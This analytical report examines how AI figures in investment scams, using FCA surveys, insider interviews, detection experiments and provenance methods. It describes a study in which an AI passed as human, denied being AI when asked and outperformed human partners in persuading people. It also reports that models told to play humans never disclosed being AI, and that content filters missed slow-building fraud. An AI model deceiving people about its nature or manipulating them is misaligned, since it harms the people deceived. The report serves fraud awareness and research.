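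The trade publication International Adviser overstated the August results. It reported that two-thirds of younger investors "regularly" use AI to help them invest, but the FCA had said "occasionally or regularly" and was describing less experienced investors. The article also dropped a comma from the FCA's sentence about trust, which made it seem that 56% of people trusted AI more than television. The FCA had said only that 56% trusted AI tools, a larger share than trusted television.

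The August survey may help explain the low rate of checking in November. A young investor who trusts AI tools might ask a chatbot whether a firm is genuine and consider that a sufficient check. This is a guess, because the FCA didn't publish a figure for how many do this.

### Reactions to pressure: the October survey

The second survey was about pressure to invest quickly, a tactic fraudsters used long before they had AI. According to AiSeek's *FCA survey* (2026), a news site's summary of the findings, the FCA again surveyed 666 people through Attest, on 9 October 2026. Respondents were aged 18 to 40 and owned investments or might buy some within a year. The survey compared their reactions to investment offers and horror films, for a release the day before Halloween.

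When an offer was presented as their last chance to buy, 37% said they might feel hurried for fear of missing out and 36% said they would become more cautious. With 666 respondents, the margin of error on each figure is almost four points, so the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. But AiSeek put the 37% in its headline, while Professional Adviser's *Brits better at spotting horror movie warning signs than investment red flags* (2026) opened with the 36%. Depending on which one they read, people would come away thinking that deadlines either work on young investors or put them off.

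Some familiar sales tactics seem to raise little suspicion. Only 12% said they would be sceptical of an investment presented as groundbreaking and new, and one in ten said its newness would make them more likely to invest. Twenty-nine percent said excitement among friends or in group chats could lead them to trust an opportunity instead of doing their own research. Fraudsters can exploit this by filling a group chat with their own accounts.

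The comparison with horror films is weaker. In a film, 65% recognised "this is your only chance" as a warning sign, and 80% recognised a character insisting that everything is safe because others are doing it. But the film questions tested whether people recognised a cliché, while the investment questions covered how they would react to an offer. Someone can know that a countdown is a sales trick and still feel hurried by it. Only 5% said a graph of a rising price would make them suspicious of the pressure it creates, but that isn't necessarily a failure, since honest investment companies publish such graphs too.

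The three surveys sampled different groups, so combining their results is risky. The November figures for under-35s include people with no investments and no plans to buy any, while everyone in the August and October surveys was at least considering investing. Those two surveys also included people aged 35 to 40, whom the November survey grouped with older adults. Investors may see more investment promotions than other people because advertisers target them. They may also know more about checking a firm, in which case the 38% who would check authorisation could be too low for young people who invest. The FCA could find out by splitting its November results between investors and everyone else.

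## How AI is used at each stage of an investment scam

Sheree Howard's claim that AI makes online scams easier to create is about fraudsters' work, so a survey of the public can't test it. Better evidence comes from victims' accounts, police intelligence and people who have worked inside scam operations.

Investment scammers have to make adverts, build a website, talk to the people who respond, run a fake trading platform and press victims to pay more. Often somebody also contacts the victims later and offers to recover their money. AI may save a lot of effort on some of these tasks and almost none on others.

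Report Fraud summarised the case of a victim who invested after seeing a celebrity's apparent endorsement in a video made with AI. Nothing in the summary suggests that the fraudsters also used AI for the platform that showed profits or to encourage the victim to invest more.

### The advert

When Martin Lewis sued Facebook in 2018, a fraudster who wanted a fake video of him would have needed an impersonator or skilful editing of real footage. Fraudsters can now make the video with software, and with little extra work they can put a different celebrity in the same advert for another country.

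The National Assessment Centre found that criminals adapt their use of generative AI to the victim. In investment fraud against individuals, they use it to produce videos and websites meant to draw in as many people as possible. They save tailored fakes for large businesses. In a February 2024 case, criminals recreated a finance worker's colleagues in a video meeting and obtained a £20 million transfer. The celebrity advert in the police case was aimed at a mass audience.

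INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that ten seconds of audio is enough to make a convincing voice clone, a figure it takes from the security company Group-IB. This matters much more for private individuals than for celebrities, who have hours of recordings online. Fraudsters might copy a private individual's voice from a short social media clip.

Plenty of evidence shows that fraudsters use deepfake adverts, although most of it depends on victims recognising the adverts as deepfakes. Some of the evidence comes from outside Britain. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, cites a November 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, on deepfake investment adverts in Sweden. According to the entry, fraudsters used the adverts to take SEK 500 million from 5,000 investors, an average of SEK 100,000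 (roughly £8,000) each.

The Swedish figures don't show how much the deepfake added, because some of those investors might also have responded to a photograph and a fake quotation. Measuring the difference would require response rates for similar scam adverts with and without a faked video, and the platforms and fraudsters hold most of that data. It is safer to say that AI makes video endorsements much cheaper to produce than to say how many extra victims they bring in.

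Many scams start with a message instead of an advert, often one that seems meant for somebody else. Fraudsters used to send the same "wrong number" text to thousands of people. Some now use AI to vary the greeting slightly for each recipient, but this seems to be at the trial stage.

### The website and the copied brand

Websites have always been easy to copy because their text, logo and layout are public. The City of London Police describe fraudsters using cloned branding from real financial firms, and victims' reports mention cloned websites alongside deepfake endorsements. AI can rewrite or translate the copied text, or invent a team of advisers with photographs and biographies. The FBI says scammers also use AI to generate fake social media profiles and identification documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

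But criminals could already build fake sites in huge numbers from templates. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that criminals used one supplier's kit to create about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). The kit was for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or card details, but scammers can just as easily buy a ready-made website for a fake investment firm.

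Asia Times, reprinting a Chainalysis report, describes an investment scam website, registered in November 2025, that impersonated a legitimate financial services firm and took cryptocurrency from victims, most of them in the United States. Investigators linked it to a scam compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand. The account doesn't mention AI. The same report lists some phishing kits at under $500, so a large operation wouldn't save much money even if AI made the website free.

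### The conversation that builds trust

AI could save fraudsters the most work in talking to victims. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied "romance-baiting", their name for the slow, relationship-based fraud also called pig butchering. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to do the work. The other 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

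In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built relationships with them. The other 13% managed the operation, took and laundered the money, and ran the technology. Low-level workers followed scripts. In the first few conversations, they had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and their managers used the answers to decide whether the target was worth pursuing. They moved promising targets to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy.

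One survivor had to play a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The gang chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details and because it would make the character seem to have her own money.

#### What AI does for the people typing

From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used the same mainstream commercial chatbot every day. A worker could paste in a victim's messages to get a suggested reply, make a clumsy draft read as if an upper-class professional had written it, or translate it into languages such as Spanish, Arabic or Italian. This lets gangs target victims in languages their workers can't write.

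The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that the need for trained staff used to limit how many victims a network could handle, and that generative AI has removed this limit. The insiders, however, said that a few operations were testing systems in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, and no insider reported software running the whole relationship alone. The main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for that much use of its model.

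These interviews are unusually direct evidence, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all scams use AI, because the researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and the operations were in one region. The cost comparison may also be out of date, since the last interviews were in 2025 and Gressel and colleagues already expected falling prices to encourage more automation.

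#### Voices and faces

Voice clones seem less useful at this stage of an investment scam. A clone works best when the victim knows the real person's voice, but the "account manager" who rings about a trading account is a stranger and can use his own. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which compares predictions about deepfakes with recorded harm, finds that voice-clone scams aimed at families make up a larger share of reported incidents than corporate cases like the £20 million transfer. The family scams typically involve a fake call from a grandchild in trouble or a fake kidnapping, not an investment.

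A victim who has exchanged messages with someone for weeks may ask for a video call. Gangs used to bring in a person who resembled the photographs. Insiders interviewed for one study said that gangs now routinely use face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls, with at least three-quarters of the 34 interviewees describing this use of synthetic media. A short video call therefore doesn't prove that an online friend is who they claim to be.

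#### An experiment with AI and human partners

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust without a worker in between, in an experiment with 22 people, mainly from a university community. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system set up to pass as human, with pauses, small typos and an invented life story. The human partners had six hours of training. Both they and the AI followed a similar plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.

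On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, standing in for the fake trading app in a real scam. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the humans 18% (about four). Participants also gave the AI higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000 if people trusted both partners equally). The AI scored higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection. Its leads on reliability and a separate measure of online trust were too small to rule out chance.

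Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages. One said the conversation was "almost addictive". Another asked directly about AI, but believed the partner's explanation that he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. So there had been clues, but people hadn't acted on them while they thought they were talking to a friend.

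The trust result is striking, but the app result is weaker than it looks from the percentages (46% against 18%). In an exact statistical test, a gap of six people would be significant only if all four who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some people may just have preferred the productivity app. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, for what the researchers say were unrelated reasons.

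The humans were university recruits, not professional fraudsters, and they fitted the chats into their working day, while the AI could almost always reply within minutes when it was "online". Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat of punishment, so they might have done better. But the AI models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are more capable.

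Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over a pension. The experiment shows that AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week with people who have agreed to chat, and can get some of them to do a small favour, but not that it would steal two and a half times as much money as a human scammer.

#### Why the AI companies' safeguards missed it

The same researchers tested whether commercial safeguards would stop a model from posing as a human. They instructed models from three leading companies to play a human, then asked each one five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times per question. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers.

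They also ran three content filters over 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days. None of the filters correctly identified any of the conversations. Some flagged a few for the wrong reasons, and one mistook a friendly message about somebody's awkwardness for harassment. By contrast, one filter caught 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which tend to contain threats and urgent demands.

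The filters failed because they checked one message at a time, and most messages in this kind of fraud are harmless. Asking about somebody's day is suspicious only if a request for money follows three weeks later. The researchers used AI-written conversations because they couldn't ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies, so the exact rates might differ in practice. But the problem would remain, because fraudsters have good reason to keep the early messages pleasant.

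### The fake trading platform

In the police case, the apparent profits on the platform probably did more than the video to make further payments seem sensible. A celebrity can get someone interested in an investment, but a rising balance makes it look as though their own money is already growing.

Fraudsters can show a false balance without AI or their own programmer. A trafficking survivor from a compound in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading site cost a little over $200 on an ordinary online marketplace. The seller supplied the source code and versions for laptops, tablets and phones.

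INTERPOL reports AI-generated dashboards in investment frauds in Asia and the Pacific, but gives no count of them. AI may well help a fraudster customise the design or fix the code, but the saving is small compared with what a single victim typically loses. A hand-coded dashboard would deceive a victim just as well, because the deception depends on the false number it shows.

### The push to pay more

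Once a victim trusts the platform, the fraudsters push for larger deposits, often by offering an opportunity that they say will close soon. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the fraudsters may invent a frozen account or a technical error, as well as the usual taxes and fees.

Insiders described the least automation at the stage when scammers take the victim's money. Across all 145 accounts, they said that low-level workers handed the victim over to senior specialists for this stage. A clumsy answer at that point could waste weeks of work. The specialist has to notice hesitation, answer unexpected objections and keep the story consistent with what the platform shows.

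Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if AI takes over the earlier conversations. Their forecast is based on how gangs worked up to 2025, and gangs could switch if they found that AI persuaded more victims to invest. On current evidence, a person handles the stage when most of the money changes hands, perhaps with AI drafting some of the replies. In the police case, the "encouragement" to invest further could have come from a person, a script or a chatbot.

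INTERPOL says that workers in scam centres are told to switch to sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay, if the investment pitch fails. This is the one tactic at this stage for which AI does more than save labour, because fraudsters can use it to make fake sexual images from ordinary photographs. They once needed a real image, so a victim who had never sent one was fairly safe. INTERPOL reports that sextortion is rising worldwide and that fraudsters increasingly combine it with investment scams, but it doesn't say how many investment victims have faced it.

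### The offer to recover the money

Some fraudsters approach the victim again after the scam has ended. In this recovery fraud, they pretend to be police officers, lawyers or specialists in tracing money, offer to recover the loss for an upfront fee, and disappear once they have the fee. The City of London Police say investigators regard it as one of the most exploitative tactics because it targets people who have already lost money.

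The approach can be very convincing without AI. Whoever ran the original scam knows the victim's name and phone number, the fake firm involved and the amount lost, and a stranger who knows all that sounds official. A fraudster who wasn't involved may have bought the information. The victim also badly wants the offer to be true.

ASIS International (2026), an association for security professionals, reports that the FBI's complaint centre received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. In one scheme, fraudsters impersonated the centre's employees. The estimated losses average about $133,000 per complaint, more than the average for investment fraud itself. That seems high for a recovery fee, so the total may include what people lost in the original scam.

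In recovery fraud, AI could write the letter from the fake law firm, forge an official's identity card or translate a phone script. Fraudsters very likely use it for some of this, since they use it routinely in the earlier stages of a scam. But AI doesn't appear in the police descriptions of recovery fraud. With or without AI, the warning sign is an offer to recover lost money in return for an upfront payment.

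### Who can run a scam now

The National Assessment Centre judges it "highly likely" that a growing range of products for sale has opened fraud to criminals with less experience or technical skill. Its examples include stolen data, kits for making identity documents, software that disguises the caller's number, and tutorials. Most of these don't depend on AI, so AI alone doesn't explain why fraud has become easier to commit.

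INTERPOL also says scams have become easier to start, which it attributes to a combination of AI tools, cryptocurrency and "fraud-as-a-service", in which criminals sell each other the parts of a scam. Some marketplaces offer fake trading platforms, money laundering and chatbots for grooming victims as a package. A beginner can buy an entire operation this way, though someone still has to find victims and persuade them to pay.

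Yet both organisations also describe fraud as the work of organised groups. The National Assessment Centre says such groups are "almost certainly" the main offenders in investment fraud, using the strongest term on the British intelligence scale. INTERPOL describes financial fraudsters as highly organised, skilled and adaptable. It says people from nearly 80 countries have been trafficked into scam centres, which first appeared in Southeast Asia and have spread to other regions.

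These findings are compatible, because beginners may be entering the business while large groups still take most of the money. The groups may also profit by selling kits to the beginners. Neither organisation gives a number for new entrants, so the claim that the barrier to entry is lower is an informed judgement about what the tools make possible. Nobody has shown that new entrants caused the rise in British investment fraud.

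INTERPOL also claims that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, can plan and execute entire fraud schemes. The steps it lists are those of extorting a hacked organisation, such as breaking into computer systems, selecting valuable data, calculating a ransom and writing the ransom note. Its example, a threat report that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2025, also concerns extortion, and is not evidence that an AI agent has run an investment scam from the advert to the final payment.

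### Is AI-assisted fraud 4.5 times more profitable?

When INTERPOL (2026) announced the assessment in March, it said that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The assessment itself calls this an estimate and cites Chainalysis, which compared cryptocurrency scams that had made visible payments to AI vendors with scams that hadn't. Burns Koven gave the underlying figures to the Senate committee:

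| Measure | Visible payments to AI vendors | No visible payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The 4.5 is a ratio of revenue, not profit. Chainalysis could see money arriving in the scammers' cryptocurrency wallets, but not what they spent on wages, adverts or the AI itself. The figure also covers only cryptocurrency scams, and the vendors were Chinese, often selling on the messaging service Telegram. A gang that paid for a chatbot by credit card would count as having no link to AI, even if it used the chatbot heavily.

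The larger problem is that successful operations can afford to buy more of everything, including AI. They also make more payments, so an analyst is more likely to spot one to an AI vendor. Either effect would produce a strong association between AI and revenue even if the AI contributed nothing.

Burns Koven's other figures make this explanation more plausible. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more "effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those using phishing kits were 688 times more effective. A small-time fraudster is unlikely to multiply his income by 238 just by buying a batch of accounts. More likely, the buyers were large operations to begin with, and the same is probably true to some extent of scammers who buy AI.

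The table also hints at what AI might be doing, if anything. Daily revenue divided by daily transfers is about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked operations and $133 for the others. This calculation is crude because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked operations collected many more payments of about the same size. Burns Koven sees signs of both wider reach and greater persuasiveness, but her figures support wider reach better.

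The 4.5 figure reflects a real difference between two groups of cryptocurrency scams, but it isn't an estimate of how much more a given fraudster would make by adopting AI. Chainalysis could estimate that by comparing what the same operations made before and after their first payment to an AI vendor, alongside operations of similar size that never paid one.

### New frauds or faster old ones

The National Assessment Centre says that criminals currently use generative AI to enhance existing threats rather than create entirely new ones, and the police largely agree. One reason to agree with them is that investment fraud could already operate on a huge scale before these tools existed. Zhimin Qian, whom a British court sentenced in November 2025, ran a fraud in China that took money from more than 128,000 people between 2014 and 2017. British police recovered over 61,000 bitcoin from her, which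 Asia Times valued at around £5 billion.

American complaint data are also consistent with fraudsters reaching more people rather than taking more money from each. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives about 42,000 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2024, with losses of $5.8 billion, and about 62,000 in 2025, with losses of $7.28 billion. Complaints rose by nearly half, while the average loss fell from about $138,000 to $117,000. Many things besides AI could have caused these changes. Chainalysis, which counts individual payments instead of complaints, found that the average scam payment rose from $782 to $2,764 over the same period, so the evidence on the amounts taken is mixed.

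The framework's estimates of AI use are also very uncertain. This type of cryptocurrency fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, makes up about 85% of investment fraud complaints, but only 6% of investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. The true share could be almost anywhere between these figures, because some cases of this fraud may not involve deepfakes.

AI could change who investment scams harm even if it only makes an old method cheaper. The gangs in Gressel and colleagues' study chose their victims carefully. They dropped people who had little money, replied slowly or kept raising doubts, because these people weren't worth weeks of a worker's time. If AI makes the conversation nearly free, gangs have less reason to drop anyone. A person with £800 in savings, whom a gang would once have ignored after two days, could get the same patient attention as someone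 with a pension pot. Nobody has measured whether this is happening yet, and victims are least likely to report small losses.

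## Why people fail to recognise AI-made promotions

Howard also said that AI makes scams harder for people to identify. Researchers can test this fairly directly by showing people real and fake recordings and counting their mistakes. Most results support her. But these experiments measure whether people can recognise AI, and someone who can't may still recognise a scam.

### The signs people used to look for

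The usual advice was to watch for bad spelling, lips out of sync with the words, a flat voice and a crude website. Each was something that fraudsters or their software did badly. Fraudsters writing in a second language made spelling mistakes. Early face-swapping programs pasted a new face onto existing footage, which could leave blurred edges and a mouth that didn't match the sound.

Developers train generative models to produce output that resembles real examples, so further training tends to remove any consistent differences between the output and the real thing. A chatbot can now write correct English for someone who doesn't speak it. The newest video models generate the speaker and the room together, so there is no visible edge where one was pasted onto the other.

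AI-generated speech has improved too. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found that listeners used pauses, filler words and changes of rhythm to decide whether a caller was human. The AI voices had these as well, partly because the researchers had typed "uh" and "um" into the scripts, which a fraudster can also do.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the flaws in 500 generated faces, 100 from each of five image models. With StyleGAN2, a model from 2020, more than half of the faces with earrings had a mismatched pair, and more than half of those with glasses had uneven frames. Neither flaw appeared in the images from GPT-5. Most of the GPT-5 faces looked too perfect, but this vaguer fault is less useful for judging adverts because photographers also retouch pictures for genuine adverts.

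### How to read the scores

In most of these experiments, people see or hear one item at a time and say whether it is real or fake. The hit rate is the share of fakes they call fake. The false alarm rate is the share of real items they wrongly call fake. If half the items are fake, then:

accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

A score of 50% is no better than guessing. Someone who tosses a coin will call half the fakes and half the real items fake, and score 50%. Someone who calls everything real will miss every fake but get every real item right, and will also score 50%.

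Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested about 118 students on five-second silent clips of people speaking. The students recognised 52.6% of the new AI-generated videos and wrongly called 24.0% of the real ones fake. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, their accuracy would be about 64%.

The students were better at spotting fakes than the researchers' phrase "barely above chance" suggests. They called 52.6% of the fakes fake, but only 24% of the real clips. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two rates would have been the same. They were at chance with clips that one free model, LTX 2.3, made from a still frame of genuine footage, calling only 25.2% of them fake.

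A suspicion is also more likely to be wrong when fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 adverts somebody sees contain an AI-generated speaker. At the students' rates, that person would catch 26 of the 50 and wrongly suspect 228 of the other 950, so only about one suspicion in ten would be right.

### Video, voices, faces and text

Several other experiments give both rates. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,203 American students on still faces and 1,901 on ten-second videos. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected answers from 1,768 players of an online listening game. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) asked 300 people to judge single voices. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) showed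 115 people celebrity pictures, half of them made with ChatGPT.

| Experiment | Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy if half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | New AI videos, no sound | 53% | 24% | 64% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Older deepfake videos | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| Müller and Choong | AI voices from 138 systems | 71% | 36% | 68% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Commercial voice clones | 61% | 33% | 64% |
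| Kramer and colleagues | Celebrity faces | 32% | 30% | 51% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Unknown faces, older model | 31% | 33% | 49% |

The best evidence that fakes have become harder to spot is a comparison within the DF26 experiment. The same students also judged fakes from two other collections, made largely by swapping or animating faces, and recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of them. Their false alarm rates were about the same for all three collections, so the new fakes were harder to recognise and the students weren't simply less suspicious of them.

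People do much better in some experiments. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people were right 75.3% of the time about a set of videos that included partly altered ones. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people scored 80.8% when asked whether a clip really showed the named speaker. Results depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. Even among the new videos in DF26, the students caught 76.5% of those from Grok Imagine but only 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1.

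#### Voices

Müller and Choong compared their game with a 2021 version. Players' hit rate on AI voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The researchers conclude that people have come to distrust genuine speech, which is plausible, but the two games used different real recordings, and the newer ones may just sound stranger. The overall hit rate is also a little misleading because it includes many old systems. It was 61.3% for commercial voice services, which a fraudster can easily buy.

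Barrington and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to a scam call. They played pairs of recordings to another 304 listeners and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one recording was a clone of the voice in the other, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two real people who had similar voices.

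The lowest score comes from the study of scam scripts. Its 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They took many AI callers for humans and many humans for AI. But Bhatti and colleagues used just two AI voices and two human speakers, and the humans were reading scripted "ums", which may have made them sound artificial. The result shows that listeners can badly misjudge particular voices, but it isn't a reliable estimate for scam calls in general.

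#### Faces

The two main experiments on newer image models seem to contradict each other. In one, people did no better than chance with ChatGPT's celebrity pictures. In the other, Guo and colleagues tested 524 people and found that faces from newer models were easier to spot than those from older ones. Before any training, participants scored 75% to 82% with GPT-5 images shown one at a time, compared with about 57% for StyleGAN2.

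Editing may explain the difference. Guo and colleagues used the images as the models produced them, and their glossy look seems to have given them away. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of each picture to match an ordinary photograph. They also used an earlier version of ChatGPT and gave it a real photograph to work from, so editing may not be the only reason. Anyone can make those adjustments in a free photo editor, and fraudsters have more reason than most people to do so.

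*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* found that, without training, even people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces scored around chance at spotting AI-generated ones. Ordinary participants did worse than chance because they tended to pick the fakes as real.

#### Text

Writing gives people fewer clues. In Gressel and colleagues' chat experiment, people could usually identify the AI once they knew there was one, but they had a week of messages to think back over. An advert may have only two sentences, and readers can't tell from correct spelling who wrote them.

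### Whether training helps

Guo and colleagues gave participants short videos and practice questions about the flaws in generated faces. People given a lesson specific to GPT-5 improved from 82% to 94% on single images. A general lesson covering all five models didn't significantly improve scores on GPT-5 faces, and it reduced accuracy on another new model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 88% to 81%. Participants who returned five months later had kept their gains.

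People can learn to spot fakes, but the most effective training covers the faults of a single model. Viewers of a scam advert don't know which model the fraudster used, and the next version may not have the same faults. A public campaign that taught people to look for odd earrings would soon have become outdated.

### Confidence and age

People tend to overrate their ability to recognise AI-made promotions. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two older collections. They told participants the right answer after every video, then showed the same videos again. Accuracy on the first viewing was 63.3% for one collection and 59.5% for the other. It rose to about 68% on the second viewing.

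Participants then rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Their average confidence was 12 to 13 points above their accuracy over both rounds, even though they had just had 80 answers marked for each collection. Some may not have read the scale as an estimate of their score, so the exact gap is uncertain.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. On one collection, more confident people were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match), but on the other the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found that people felt equally sure about real and fake videos, although they correctly identified 79% of the real ones and 72% of the fakes.

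These experiments suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, although the FCA's confidence figures, 62% and 49%, can't be compared directly with accuracy scores.

The evidence on whether age affects recognition varies with the type of material. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 61 adults aged 18 to 37 and 86 aged 60 to 89 to rate faces on how real they looked, using a scale centred on zero. Both groups rated AI-generated faces as more real than genuine photographs. The older group gave the fakes an average of 1.28 and the younger group 0.43, while both gave real faces just under 0.2. The fakes were made with StyleGAN2, and participants saw each for a few seconds while lying in a brain scanner.

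Guo and colleagues found that 18- to 24-year-olds were the most accurate with newer face images. But Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend either, though their age comparison stopped at 49 and so didn't cover pensioners.

Young people may therefore have some advantage with pictures, but that doesn't make them good at the task. The students who scored 49% on still faces had an average age under 20.

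### What laboratory tests leave out

Participants in these experiments usually know that some of the material is fake. In *What I See is What I Hear*, they were told this and could replay each clip as often as they liked. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites research showing that advance warning affects whether people recognise synthetic speech.

The FCA's survey gives a rough idea of how much less suspicious people are when nobody has warned them. If people wrongly suspected 24% of genuine investment adverts, as the students did with real clips, someone who saw ten of them would have a 94% chance of suspecting at least one (1 − 0.76¹⁰). Yet two-thirds of adults didn't report seeing any promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Some of them probably saw few investment adverts or forgot their suspicions, but most people are surely less wary at home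 than in a test, so they wrongly suspect fewer genuine adverts but also miss more fake ones.

Small screens probably make AI-made promotions harder to recognise. Kramer and colleagues excluded anyone using a mobile phone because the pictures would have been too small, but many people see these adverts on phones. Guo and colleagues found some flaws in skin texture that were recognisable only under magnification. Platforms also compress videos, which blurs fine detail in both real and fake footage. Viewers may also be distracted by cooking or television.

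A familiar face can make a fake more believable. In the celebrity experiment, people recognised an estimated 34% of the fakes when they barely knew the person's face and 29% when they knew it very well. They also accepted more of the genuine photographs when they knew the face well, so familiarity mainly made them readier to say "real". People may not be much better at detecting fakes of familiar voices. In a study reported in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), participants identified a clone of a professor's voice they knew as fake in only 37% of cases. Neither experiment involved someone whom participants trusted for financial advice, as many people trust Martin Lewis.

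But some laboratory conditions make fakes harder to recognise than they are in real life. A silent five-second clip contains less evidence than a one-minute advert with sound, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer recordings more accurately. Outside the laboratory, people can also look things up. When Kramer and colleagues put two genuine photographs of the celebrity beside each picture, a new group of participants recognised 56% of the fakes, up from 32%.

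### Detection software

Automated detectors look for traces that people may not see. Developers give a program thousands of real and fake examples, and it learns patterns that separate them, such as slight irregularities in texture or in movement between frames. It then scores how likely each new file is to be fake.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent video detectors. They measured performance as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. The nine scored between 76% and 94% on an established collection of deepfakes, but only between 44% and 70% on the new AI videos. Developers had trained all nine on a collection from 2019, before the newer kind of fake existed.

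When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from one newer model, it scored at least 93% on videos from three commercial models that weren't in its training data, but only 70% on those from a fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining it on a different model's videos instead made almost no difference overall, and a third choice made it worse. Developers can't easily predict which examples will help a detector catch the next generation of fakes.

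Detectors can be very accurate on familiar material. One that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested correctly classified 97% of still faces, far more than the students in the study did. But the better of their video detectors was right only 49% of the time, because it labelled 86% of the real videos fake, and the students did much better.

For voices, the detector in the listening game was 94.5% accurate. Its developers had trained it on a mix of public and internal data, so some of the fakes may have resembled its training data. Even at that accuracy, false alarms are a problem when fakes are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 adverts with 50 fakes, a detector that was wrong 5.5% of the time would catch 47 fakes and wrongly flag 52 real adverts, so about half its warnings would be false. That might be acceptable if a platform's staff reviewed each warning, but less so if viewers had to interpret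 the warnings themselves.

### Labels and provenance marks

Another approach is to mark AI content when someone makes it, so that nobody has to detect it later. There are three main methods:

- A visible label tells viewers that AI made or altered the content. The uploader may declare this, or the platform may add the label after finding a hidden mark.
- An invisible watermark is a pattern that the generator builds into the image or sound. People don't notice it, but matching software can find it, often even after some compression or cropping.
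- A provenance record is information attached to a file about which camera or program made it and how someone edited it. A digital signature shows whether anybody has changed the record. The best-known standard is C2PA, which appears to users as Content Credentials.

A watermark or record can work even on a flawless video from a brand-new model, but the company behind the model has to add it. Three of the seven video models in DF26 were open-source, so people can run them on their own computers and may be able to switch off any marking. Shykula and colleagues also used paid access to four commercial models and obtained clips without visible watermarks or logos. Some of those clips may have contained invisible watermarks, but a viewer on a phone wouldn't know.

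Marks can also disappear. A screenshot or re-recording of a video doesn't include the original's provenance record, and many websites strip this information from uploads. A fraudster who has to declare AI use can also lie about it.

A video without an AI label may be genuine, but it may also come from a model that adds no marks, or somebody may have removed them. Labels could do some harm if people come to assume that anything without one is real. A label doesn't prove fraud, since an authorised firm can use AI in an honest advert. Even a perfect provenance record shows only where a video came from. If a fraudster filmed himself with an ordinary camera and falsely promised to double people's money, the recording would still be authentic.

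### Judging the offer instead

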